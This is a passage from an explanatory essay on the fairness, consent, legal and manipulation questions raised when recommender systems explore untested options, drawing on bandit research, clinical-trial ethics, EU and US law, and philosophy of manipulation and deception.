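If the richer town does a share s of the trials, the paper's formulas give a gain of 4s for the poorer town and 2.86 − 5.6s for the richer town, in multiples of the logarithm of T. The product of these gains is highest when s is about 26%. The table shows each town's long-run regret in the same units. For a million users, one unit is about 14.

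| Division of the trials | Poorer town | Richer town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each town learns on its own | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Equal number of trials | 2.00 | 2.80 | 4.80 |
| Nash solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

Splitting the trials equally would leave the richer town hardly better off than on its own. The shared restaurant is further below what its diners already have, so they lose more on each trial and need only about half as many trials to rule it out. The Nash solution accounts for both differences, and its total regret is about 10% above the minimum. When Baek and Farias simulated the example with 3,000 users, the increase was only 4.7%.

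Their algorithm, called PF-UCB (for "proportionally fair"), works towards this division without knowing the true values in advance:

1. Find the option with the highest optimistic estimate for each group.
2. Use the average results so far to calculate what share of each option's trials each group should do.
3. When a user arrives, check whether they can use any of the options from step 1 for which their group has done no more than its share. If so, recommend it.
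4. Otherwise, recommend the option with the best average.

Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the proportion of the total gain from sharing data that a fair division gives up. In the example, the total gain falls from 2.86 to 2.45, a price of 14%. For G groups, the price is at most

1 − r · (2√G − 1)/G,

where r compares the largest gain available to the least fortunate group with the largest gain available to the most fortunate one. If r is 1, the limit is 25% for four groups and 81% for a hundred. In randomly generated examples the price was much lower, with a median of 7% for three groups and only 1.5% for fifty. It was higher in examples where one group could use every option and each of the others had only two, with a median of 33% for three groups and 52% for fifty.

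Baek and Farias also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. Their data covered about 5,700 patients from nine countries, for whom doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. They fitted a model that predicts which of three dose ranges suits a patient, then calculated how much each racial group would gain from sharing data. They label the groups only A, B and C.

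| Policy | Gain for race A | Gain for race B | Gain for race C | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total regret | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Nash solution | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

The gain for race C more than tripled, while the total fell by only 0.8%. Most of race C's increase came from race B, whose gain fell by over a quarter. When Baek and Farias grouped patients by age instead, the shift between groups was smaller. The gain for patients under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4, the gain for older patients fell from 54.9 to 48.7, and the total fell by 5.7%. The age groups had less to learn from each other because the model already used age to predict the dose.

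These figures are long-run calculations, and neither policy was used to set a patient's dose. The calculation also treats every wrong dose range as equally bad. Still, it is good evidence that a system can sometimes shift the burden between groups with almost no increase in the total, which makes it hard to defend leaving one group with nearly all of it.

An operator should be careful about applying the Nash solution to groups of very different sizes, because it divides total regret in a way that, in the long run, doesn't depend on how many people are in each group. With a million users, the poorer town's total regret is about 41. That is negligible when spread over 500,000 diners, but in a town with 1,000 diners it comes to about 0.04 each. The result also depends on which groups the operator chooses to compare, since a division that is fair between races may be unfair between age groups.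 Within a group, the same few people might still do all the exploring.

### What different users are willing to try

Baek and Farias assume that the system can send any user to any option available to that user's group. If users can refuse, some may agree to try options that others would always refuse. In the earlier example, A is worth either 0.55 or 0.65 and B has a mean of 0.5, so no recommendation can persuade anyone to try B. Now suppose one user in ten finds A worth 0.2 less than everyone else does, while B's value is the same for all. These users prefer B from the start, so exploring it places no burden on them. Once one of them has tried B, the system can recommend it to everybody if it is worth 1.

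*Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) analyses how differences between users affect what a system can learn. It sorts users into types, such as vegans and meat-eaters. If the system can see each user's type, adding new types never reduces the set of options that existing types can be persuaded to try, and may enlarge it, because one type's experience can give another type a reason to try something new.

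Variety among users can make learning harder if the system can't see their types. Suppose vegans and meat-eaters are equally common and choose between a familiar restaurant and a new one. One type gets 3 from the familiar restaurant and would get 4 from the new one, while the other type gets 2 and would get 0. Initially, no one knows which type would do better at the new restaurant, so both prefer the familiar one, which is worth 2.5 on average compared with 2 for the new one.

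If the system has data showing that the first diner was a vegan, it can immediately work out who should go to the new restaurant. Without that information, a 3 and a 2 are equally likely in either case, so observing more diners doesn't help. Nobody ever tries the new restaurant, and the average result stays at 2.5 instead of rising to 3. If all diners were vegans, the first result would have been enough.

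Immorlica and colleagues show that a system that learns a user's type only after making a recommendation, for example through a survey, can still explore everything it could have explored if it had known the type in advance. It guesses each user's type before recommending an option and uses the result only if the guess was right. With ten types, this takes about ten times as long.

Rare user types also slow exploration. In the method that Immorlica and colleagues propose, each phase of exploration continues until every type has appeared a set number of times. If one user in a thousand belongs to a type, the system waits an average of a thousand arrivals for each of that type's trials. This delay gives an operator who wants to finish quickly a reason to leave such users out.

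### Choosing the explorers

An operator could choose explorers by lottery, by rotation, by asking for volunteers, or by selecting the users likely to lose least or those likely to benefit most.

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of exploring and needs no information about users. It is probably the best available rule for people who use a service only once, because they can't take turns. Rotation produces more even results over time, but the system has to recognize returning users. It should also count losses instead of trials, since one user may lose 0.1 by trying a new film and another may lose 0.4.

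Asking the users with the least to lose to explore keeps the total burden low. If A is worth 0.6 to one user and 0.9 to another, having the first user try B instead of the second reduces the loss by 0.3. This seems fair when the burden shifts between groups, as it does if jazz fans test new jazz albums and rock fans test new rock albums, but much less fair when the same people have the worst alternatives every time, like diners in the poorer town.

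The operator could also choose people who will use what the system learns. Someone who tries B when A is worth 0.9 breaks even after eight return visits. This rule matches burdens to benefits better than the others, but the operator has to predict who will return, and loyal customers may dislike getting more of the experiments.

Asking for volunteers avoids choosing for people, but there may be too few of them. In the example with 102 users and 102 new options, nine volunteers sharing all the trials would just break even. With only five, each would explore about 20 times and end up about 4 behind, while everyone else would gain about 5. As with paid explorers, volunteers' results may be unrepresentative.

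Before applying any of these rules, an operator should exclude from exploration any users whom a bad result could seriously harm. This usually adds little to the others' burden. If two of the 102 users never explore, the remaining 100 do an average of 1.02 trials each instead of one, which adds less than 0.01 to each person's loss. The rule of least expected loss needs particular care, because a person with few good alternatives appears to have little to lose. People can also volunteer because they lack good alternatives, especially when the operator pays.

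Medical research has long faced this problem. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) notes that international guidelines call for burdens and benefits to be shared fairly, and for researchers to justify any exclusion. Excluding people to protect them can harm them later. Vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women, partly because of possible harm to the fetus, so these women and their infants often go without protection against dangerous infections.

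It therefore makes sense to fully exempt vulnerable users only from trials of options they would never use. If they might use an option later, the operator could test it on less vulnerable people first and then, if it seems safe, run a smaller, more closely monitored trial with the vulnerable group.

Several of the rules can unintentionally put too much of the burden on new users. A system has little data on what a newcomer likes, so all options look about equally good and exploring seems to sacrifice little. A rotation that always picks whoever has explored least will pick newcomers first. Yet newcomers may leave before they benefit, and some evidence suggests that they tolerate less exploration than regular users.

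Nudging based on users' total results has the opposite effect. Newcomers have the lowest totals, so regular users explore for them, and a regular user could avoid exploring by opening a new account. An operator could solve both problems by comparing average results per visit and having users explore for others only after several visits. Newcomers would still get some exploratory recommendations while the system learned their tastes, but these would mainly benefit the newcomers themselves.

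A lottery among all users gives a group that makes up 1% of them only about ten of every thousand trials. If the true success rate is 50%, the margin of error for that group is about 31 percentage points, compared with about 3 for everyone else. This imprecision doesn't matter much when the group's results follow the same pattern as the majority's. But if they differ, an option that suits the majority may be bad for the group, and the system would take a long time to detect it.

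Testing more within the group places a heavier burden on each member. If each trial takes eight later uses to offset, a hundred trials take 800. In a group of 10,000, that means 8% of members using the option once, but in a group of 200, members would have to use it four times each on average. Under a rule that weighs only the group's own gains and losses, the operator would often not explore for a group that small.

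The group then goes unserved, which is also a burden. Chien and colleagues report that women have notably more adverse drug reactions than men, although few trials look for differences between the sexes. They also describe trials that excluded people because of their language or birthplace. A recommender could exclude groups in a similar way without any explicit rule, for instance by exploring only with users who have long histories or write reviews in the main language.

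The operator can reduce the number of trials a small group needs by starting from the majority's results and testing only where the group is likely to differ. It can then compensate the explorers for the remaining trials out of what the platform earns from all its users. A hundred trials at 0.4 each cost 40, which is 0.2 per person in a group of 200 but only 0.00004 per person on a platform with a million users.

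## When users must be told and asked

Even a fair lottery for choosing explorers could run without users' knowledge, so an operator also has to decide what to tell users and whether to ask for their consent. The operator could tell them that the system sometimes explores, how often it explores, or which recommendations are exploratory. Identifying the exploratory recommendations would protect users best, but it would also prevent the most exploration. In the running example, a user who learns that A is worth 0.9 and that B is untested will refuse B.

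### Forms of consent

Most services rely on users accepting terms of service, which may mention testing or research. Because everyone takes part and few people read the terms, this doesn't affect what the service can learn, but it also makes a user's acceptance very weak evidence that they agree to exploration.

Facebook relied on this kind of consent for an experiment that caused public outrage in 2014. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, the company and scientists at Cornell University assigned 700,000 users to see slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language or no change in their news feeds for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1% fewer positive words in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts used 0.07% fewer negative words. These effects were tiny, but the users didn't know they were in a study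 and couldn't leave it, and a gloomier feed could have harmed some of them.

An operator could instead tell users that some recommendations are experiments, and roughly how many. In theory, an accurate notice only stops a system from exploring more than informed users would accept, because incentive-compatible exploration works even when users know the rule. Under the best rule for the second user in the running example, the operator could tell that user that one in three recommendations for B is an experiment, and the user would still accept. If the system always sent the second user to B, the operator would have to say one in two, and the user would refuse.

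Real users may react more strongly than this, and knowing about an experiment can change its result. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, describes an employer who wants to test whether employees save more for retirement if a letter tells them what their colleagues save. Announcing the test in advance would change how employees respond to the letters. A permanent notice on a recommender should distort results less, since users can't tell which recommendations are exploratory.

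An opt-out lets users who object avoid exploration, and the system shows them only what it already expects to be best. This barely affects exploration if few users opt out. If 20 users opted out in the earlier example with 102 users and 102 new options, each remaining user's expected loss from exploring would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5. But self-interested users do best to opt out and let others explore, provided they still benefit from the results. If fewer than nine users remained, they would be too few to break even and would have reason to leave too.

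An operator could prevent this by withholding new discoveries from everyone who opts out, but that would penalize people for refusing. Most people leave default settings alone, so exploration would probably continue with users who never noticed the choice.

Asking users to agree to each trial gives them the most control. It also rules out persuasion, so the operator would usually have to pay users to explore. Asking is easiest in a list, where a service can label a film as new and largely untested and let viewers skip it. A navigation app that gives one route at a time would have to interrupt the driver before each trial.

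Operators can also debrief users afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends this when telling them in advance would distort an experiment. Debriefing comes after the choice, so it can't lead users to refuse that trial, though regular users may remember it next time. It could let people delete their data, claim compensation or disregard a bad result when judging the service, but it is little use to someone who has already suffered serious harm.

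### When only some users agree

Opt-outs and individual agreement also affect what the system learns, because users who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose option A is worth 0.6 to everyone. Option B is worth 0.8 to the 30% of users who are adventurous and 0.4 to the rest. If only adventurous users agree to try B, the system will estimate B's value at 0.8 and recommend it to everyone. The other 70% then lose 0.2 each time they take B instead of A, until their results correct the estimate.

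*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) raises a similar concern about trials of public policies. People who volunteer may be unusually enthusiastic about research, so an effect that looks large in a small trial may shrink when the policy reaches everyone.

Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, show how to correct part of this bias. They cite a US job-training programme in which only 60% of the workers assigned to training chose to take it, while about 2% of those in the comparison group got training anyway. If more productive workers were more likely to accept, comparing trained with untrained workers would overstate the benefit. Ngo and colleagues instead compare people by what the system recommended to them, which is random:

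effect of B = (average result if recommended B − average result if recommended A) / (share taking B if recommended B − share taking B if recommended A).

Suppose workers assigned to training did 0.058 better on average than the others. The assignment raised the share who got training by 58 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the training itself is 0.058/0.58 = 0.1.

In one of the paper's simulations, the true effect was 0.5. Simply comparing people who took the treatment with those who didn't gave an estimate that stayed off by about 0.1, while the error of the corrected estimate kept falling. It fell slowly because the system could generally explore with only 0.1% to 0.8% of users without giving the rest a reason to stop following its advice.

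The correction requires the system to make random recommendations to people who may decline them. It therefore works for users who turn down B, but not for users who have opted out of exploratory recommendations, because the system gets no data on how B would suit them. It also assumes that an option has the same effect on everyone, so it wouldn't work in the example with the adventurous users. An operator who relies on volunteers should expect to learn mainly about them, and should check early results from other users before recommending a new option widely.

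### The argument from prior agreement

If asking explorers at the time leads to refusals, an operator might argue that they would have agreed beforehand. Suppose A is worth 0.9 and 102 users are about to arrive in random order for a single round of the earlier example, in which the second user tries B for the benefit of the 100 who follow. Someone who doesn't yet know their place expects to gain

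(100 × 0.05 − 0.4) / 102 ≈ 0.045.

Every self-interested user would therefore accept the plan in advance. The second user would refuse only after learning that they were second. On this argument, the earlier choice should count, because the later refusal reflects only bad luck in a draw that was worth entering. Similarly, someone who buys fire insurance can't reclaim the premium just because their house didn't burn down.

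In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi applied this idea to social arrangements, proposing that we judge them as if we had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Someone who judged the plan that way and cared about the average result would accept it. John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he argued that people who didn't know their place in society would give priority to whoever ended up worst off. Under that rule, they would consider only the explorer, who may get nothing instead of 0.9, and reject the plan. Rawls meant his rule for the basic institutions of a society, and it seems far too cautious for choosing films, though it is more appealing when a trial could ruin somebody's health.

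The argument weakens when users know something about their place in the order. Someone who knows only that they are among the first ten expects to break even, because the possible loss of 0.4 cancels eight possible gains of 0.05. Someone who knows they are among the first five expects to lose 0.05. People who join a service on launch day, or who always drive before the morning traffic data come in, therefore have good reason to refuse a plan that suits everyone else.

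An early user who wrongly believed they were late might agree to exploration, but an operator who could correct the mistake shouldn't rely on that agreement. A user's agreement to a random draw also doesn't justify choosing explorers another way. If the system picks explorers because they are new or have few alternatives, users need to know that before they agree.

High stakes are a more serious problem. If B's bad outcome is the injury from earlier, valued at −20, the plan fails with 102 users. With 1,002 users it passes again, and each user's expected gain is about 0.040, nearly as much as in the harmless case, but one person still faces a 50% chance of injury.

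A person might reasonably accept this gamble beforehand, since the chance of being the one injured is about 1 in 2,000 and people take similar risks for small benefits. Holding them to it once they know they are the explorer is much harder to justify. Medical trials let participants withdraw at any time, even though they agreed to take part before finding out which treatment they would get.

Finally, most users have never agreed to such a plan. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If a user would have accepted a plan, that is evidence that the plan is beneficial and perhaps fair, but it doesn't mean they consented. The argument from hypothetical consent also covers only people who share in the gains. It can't justify sending experimental traffic past the homes of people who don't use the app, or testing a product on a passing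 visitor when only regular customers will use the results.

Meyer defends some experiments without consent on similar but more limited grounds. She requires that the risk be low, that the people exposed come from the group that stands to benefit, and that asking for consent would spoil the results. She also wants people with no stake in the project to review it in advance, since the subjects can't judge the risks for themselves. These conditions would permit much exploration in recommending films or restaurants. They give little support to a company that avoids asking only because users would say no.

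An operator can get closer to real prior agreement by explaining the rule for choosing who explores when people sign up, before anyone knows who will be chosen, and by letting them decline without losing the service. This is probably enough when trials are minor and reversible and explorers are chosen at random or in rotation. When a trial could do lasting harm, the operator should ask the person who would bear that harm for consent.

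### What medicine requires

Doctors who assign treatments at random face a similar conflict between present and future patients. The usual ethical condition for such trials is clinical equipoise, which the philosopher Benjamin Freedman defined in 1987 as genuine uncertainty among medical experts about which treatment is better. An individual doctor may have a hunch about which is better, but no patient gets a treatment that the profession as a whole considers inferior.

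The running example shows that equipoise can be ambiguous. Once A has turned out to be worth 0.9, B is equally likely to be better or worse, but it can be better by only 0.1 and worse by 0.9, so any expert would advise a patient to take A. If equipoise means that experts have no reason to prefer either option, it fails here. It would hold if A were worth 0.5, B's expected value, but then exploring would not leave the patient worse off on average. An operator who applied equipoise strictly would therefore give up most of the exploration that requires incentives.

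Equipoise doesn't remove the need for consent, because patients may care about things on which experts have no special authority. Meyer and colleagues mention the historic trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour. Many women would have strongly preferred one operation even if both were equally effective against cancer. But neither law nor ethics always requires individual consent to a minimal-risk trial that compares treatments already in ordinary use.

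Concealment is an accepted part of medical trials. Li and Slivkins (2022), in *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, study how a trial could use it to attract patients. Statisticians would like to assign treatments evenly, but each patient wants the treatment that looks best and may not join otherwise. In the proposed design, a short first stage collects data, which the trial uses to give later patients a better-than-even chance of getting the better treatment. Patients know the design, but not the results so far or which treatment they get.

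Suppose patients outside the trial would take A, with an expected value of 0.6. An even split between A and B is worth 0.55 on average, so nobody joins. If the first stage has revealed the value of both treatments, always giving the better one would be worth 0.8. The trial can therefore assign 80% of patients evenly and give the other 20% the better treatment:

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Patients are now barely willing to take part, and the trial still randomly assigns a large share of them to each treatment. Li and Slivkins prove that no trial patients would willingly join can estimate the effects more accurately than theirs by more than a constant factor.

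This is more acceptable in a clinical trial than on a shopping site for two reasons. First, trials normally keep interim results secret to protect the research, since patients and doctors who saw them might become biased towards the treatment that was ahead. Second, regulation typically requires researchers to fix the design in advance and, in essence, reveal it to patients as part of informed consent. Li and Slivkins acknowledge that in many other settings it is problematic to assume that the designer can hide information and commit to a fixed rule. Even in medicine, their design is hard to reconcile with equipoise, because the trial keeps assigning some patients to a treatment that its own early data suggest is worse. A committee that can stop the trial when the evidence becomes strong enough would be an important safeguard.

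Ngo and colleagues raise two concerns in their ethics statement. Recommending a treatment with unknown effects may put undue risk on one person for the benefit of others, which in some medical settings may violate the duty to do no harm. Withholding earlier patients' results to change someone's behaviour may be manipulative and restrict their autonomy. Informed consent could address both concerns, but only if people understood that the system was withholding results and why. Ngo and colleagues leave study designers and policymakers to weigh the benefits and harms. Since designers have an interest in their own studies, the outside review Meyer demands also seems necessary.

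Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) were among the first to ask what research ethics means for systems that run experiments autonomously. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, they apply three principles for research on people: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimizing their risk) and justice (distributing risk fairly). They consider the questions urgent because such systems are entering transport and health care, where large populations depend on them. They also warn that some common safeguards may not work.

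One likely reason is that a board can review an ordinary A/B test before it starts, including every version that users might see. A bandit algorithm chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones and may never stop. Nobody can approve each trial in advance, so a board has to approve the rule for choosing trials, with limits on what the system may try and on whom. Consent to an experiment with a start and an end also doesn't fit a system that explores continually.

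### How people react to experiments

Public anger at the Facebook study may reflect more than a wish to be asked. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues found that people can object more to an experiment comparing two policies than to either policy alone. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety steps. Some participants read that he had the steps printed on doctors' badges, some that he put them on posters, and some that he ran an experiment to compare the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

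In the four studies where the researchers analysed people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although nobody had agreed to that either. The pattern also appeared among health-care professionals and in a scenario where patients at a walk-in clinic already got one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free.

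Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn argue in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) that much of this effect is a statistical mistake. Suppose a restaurant tests two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of guests, but the test is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them object to testing itself. They think an experiment should instead be compared with the policy each person likes least. When they estimated this for seven of the original scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, which is nearly the same.

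Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered with five studies in which 1,955 participants each rated two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of the five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than people's least-liked policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, 37% of participants ranked the experiment as the best choice, while 44% ranked it as the worst.

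In 2023, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but they concluded from six modified versions that the aversion doesn't generalize. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) object that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why the result differed. Some people do seem to dislike experiments as such, but the share appears to depend heavily on the scenario and on how researchers describe it.

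Meyer calls the inconsistency the "A/B illusion" and argues that if a company may impose either of two untested policies on everyone, it should also be allowed to compare them. This is a strong argument about new page designs or ranking methods. It applies much less to the explorer in the running example. There, the system has good evidence that A is better for that user and recommends B anyway, so objecting to the recommendation isn't an example of the illusion. In response to Meyer, the legal scholar Ryan Calo pointed out that companies sometimes experiment to get more money out of their users, and that without notice nobody can tell which experiments are harmless.

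Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, asked 499 US social media users about academic experiments. Of nine features that might affect their concern about a study, respondents most often rated participants' awareness of it as extremely important (38.3%). The type of data collected was extremely important to 21.2%, and the length of data collection to 11.2%. Respondents nevertheless rated four past experiments as somewhat acceptable on average. One experiment in the survey had publicly corrected false political posts.

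These results support telling users about trials more strongly than they support asking permission for each one. The survey was about academic research, and its participants had volunteered for a paid online study, so they may be more tolerant of research than most users. People may also judge a company's experiments more harshly if they suspect a commercial motive.

Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* proposes citizen juries, advisory boards and workshops to give users a say in how platforms run experiments. Such a panel could be a practical substitute for prior agreement. Its members would approve a rule for exploration without knowing whether they themselves would be shown exploratory options, and they could reject rules that put too much of the burden on newcomers or other identifiable groups. But they couldn't consent on behalf of a person who faced a serious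 risk.

### What the law requires

In ordinary cases, neither the EU's main laws on platforms and AI nor the US rules on human research require a recommender to ask users before it explores.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, meaning services that publish what users or sellers upload, but exempts most small companies. Under Article 27, a platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. It must state which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't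 based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's preferences or behaviour.

A platform that gives every new item a large ranking bonus should probably list novelty among its main parameters. One that explores with 1% of users could argue that exploration isn't among its most important criteria and leave it out. The Act doesn't require a platform to label individual recommendations as exploratory. Switching off profiling would stop a system from using a person's history to explore their tastes, but it doesn't opt them out of item exploration, because a platform can show a new video to randomly chosen people without knowing anything about them. These rules generally don't cover a streaming service that offers only its own licensed films.

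The EU's AI Act requires consent to some experiments. Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market, for example in recruitment, education or credit scoring. Except in certain law-enforcement cases, participants must give informed consent after being told the test's purpose, its duration and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations or decisions about them. A test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once for the same length of time.

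This comes close to consent for each trial, but it applies to few recommenders. Recommenders for films, restaurants, routes and ordinary shopping aren't on the high-risk list. A system that places targeted job adverts can be, but the consent rules cover testing before launch, not exploration during normal use, when a bandit algorithm does most of its learning. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies whether or not a system is being tested.

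In the United States, the main rules on human research are the Common Rule (45 CFR 46). It applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that pays for its own experiments is normally outside the rule, and could also argue that they don't meet this definition because it only wants to improve its service. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that random assignment alone may not make an evaluation research. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical trials of drugs and medical devices, which apply even when a company pays for the trial.

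Where the Common Rule does apply, an ethics board can still waive consent. The main conditions are that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver, and that the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. When appropriate, researchers must give participants further information afterwards. Many harmless exploratory recommendations could probably meet these conditions, but somebody independent would have to check that they do.

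Studies that universities run through a platform may also get little scrutiny. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare adverts for COVID-19 vaccination in six countries. The ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin found the study exempt and approved it without informed consent, because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals.

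## Judging whether the steering is manipulative

An operator can meet its legal duties, and even publish how it explores, while users still feel that it tricked them. Whether they are right depends on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers dispute. It helps to apply their definitions to the same recommendation. In the running example, suppose A has turned out to be worth 0.9 and the system recommends B, with an expected value of 0.5, to the second user. This can happen in three ways:

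- With an understood policy, the operator has published its rule and the user understands it. The system always recommends B if A is worth 0.3, and half the time if A is worth 0.9.
- With an unread policy, the operator has put the same rule in its terms of service, but nobody reads them.
- With a false claim, the system tells the user that B is the best choice for them.

### What counts as manipulation

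The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Pressure matters little here, since users can ignore a recommendation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence on people's decisions that they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It usually exploits some weakness in how they decide. The understood policy seems not to be manipulative by this definition, because the user knows how the system works and can allow for it, even without knowing whether a particular recommendation is an experiment. The unread policy passes only if the rule is easy to find, for instance one tap below the recommendation. The false claim fails because it works only if the user doesn't realize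 what the system is doing.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation needn't be hidden. In one of his examples, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how the target reacts. If two users get the same recommendation under the unread policy and only one has read the terms, the view implies that the operator manipulates only the user who hasn't, although it treated both the same way. The view also suggests that the remedy is to educate users, when the fault may lie with the operator.

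Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as a form of trickery that doesn't respect this capacity. The word "sufficiently" in the 2015 definition allows for degrees of engagement. A user who understands the policy can weigh the chance that a recommendation is an experiment, so the operator engages their judgement, though it withholds a fact that would change their mind.

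Sunstein argues that disclosure doesn't always prevent manipulation, since a cinema that announced subliminal adverts in its previews would still be manipulating its audience. But this is a weak comparison with exploration, because a user who knows the exploration rule can discount the advice, whereas a viewer can't reason about a message too brief to notice. Disclosing the rule in a policy that users don't read is harder to defend, because in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein lists burying key terms in fine print as a form of manipulation.

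The philosopher Robert Noggle sees manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. Examples of such norms are that a belief should be true and that fear should be in proportion to the danger. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential one, but rejects it.

This account can count the policy as manipulative even when the user understands it. Before getting any advice, the second user thinks A is worth 0.6 on average. If A is actually worth 0.9, the recommendation for B moves that estimate further from the truth, to 0.5. The operator designed a rule that does this because the user would otherwise refuse B. This is manipulation if the norm is that beliefs should be true, but not if they only need to fit the evidence a person has, since 0.5 is what the user should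 conclude from that evidence. The second norm seems more reasonable as a standard for the user, but it is lenient for an operator that controls what evidence the user gets.

Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have to do it. An operator that tries to help users understand its policy does care, because the explanation gives them their reason for following the advice, which is that B is as good for them as A on average. An operator that publishes the rule but doesn't mind whether anyone reads it is careless. One test is whether the operator would keep a clear explanation even if it made fewer people accept B.

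Klenk doesn't consider manipulation wrong by definition. Parents, for example, often influence small children without revealing reasons that the children couldn't grasp. So even if exploration is manipulative in his sense, someone still has to show that it is wrong.

### Withholding a true fact

In all three versions, the system withholds the fact that A is worth 0.9. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, asks when it is wrong to persuade someone while deliberately leaving out true information. In his main example, Anna argues with Bob about abortion and avoids mentioning facts about fetal development. She believes her conclusion is right and fears the facts would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and argues that it disrespects Bob's autonomy unless Bob had a compelling reason to expect it.

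Whether withholding information is manipulative depends largely on what people expect. Courts keep some evidence about a defendant's past from jurors, but jurors know about such rules, so lawyers who leave that evidence out don't manipulate them. Similarly, a user who understands the exploration policy expects the system to withhold results, and can look for information elsewhere or ignore the advice. Users who haven't read the policy have no reason to expect this. Breakey adds that mentioning a fact only in the fine print still counts as suppressing it if the purpose was to keep people from noticing it.

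Exploration is harder to defend than Anna's silence in one respect. The operator withholds A's value because knowing it would lead the user to the right conclusion, whereas Anna withholds facts that she thinks would lead Bob to the wrong one. Strictly speaking, this puts exploration outside Breakey's definition, which requires persuaders to believe what they argue for, but he notes that cases outside it may be wrong for the same reasons.

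He also suggests a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can't work with the other person's understanding and consent. Incentive-compatible exploration passes as a policy, since it works even when everybody knows the rule, but a single exploratory recommendation fails because a user who learned it was an experiment would refuse it. Much of the disagreement about exploration is over whether to judge the policy or the individual recommendation.

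### Lying and deception in a formal model

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes between lying, deception and damage. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so it requires words with an accepted meaning. Roughly, a message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another one that would have left the listener with more accurate beliefs. Whether a message is damaging depends on its consequences.

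These definitions give a clear result for the second user when A is worth 0.9:

| Message | Probability the user gives to the truth about A |
|---|---|
| No advice | 50% |
| "Take B" under the understood policy | 33% |
| "Take B" when the user assumes all advice is sincere | 0% |
| "Take A" | 100% |

"Take B" is therefore deceptive even when the user knows the policy, although it isn't a lie. It is also damaging on average, since the user gives up 0.4. When A is worth 0.3, the same message isn't deceptive, because it raises the probability the user assigns to the truth from 50% to 67%.

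When A is worth 0.9, the system's evidence favours A, so telling a user "B is the best choice for you" is a lie, even if B later turns out to be worth 1. If users knew that the system always used this phrase in place of "take B", they would draw the same conclusions from either, and the lie would deceive them no more than the bare recommendation does. But real users are likely to take the words at face value, which is presumably why an operator would choose them.

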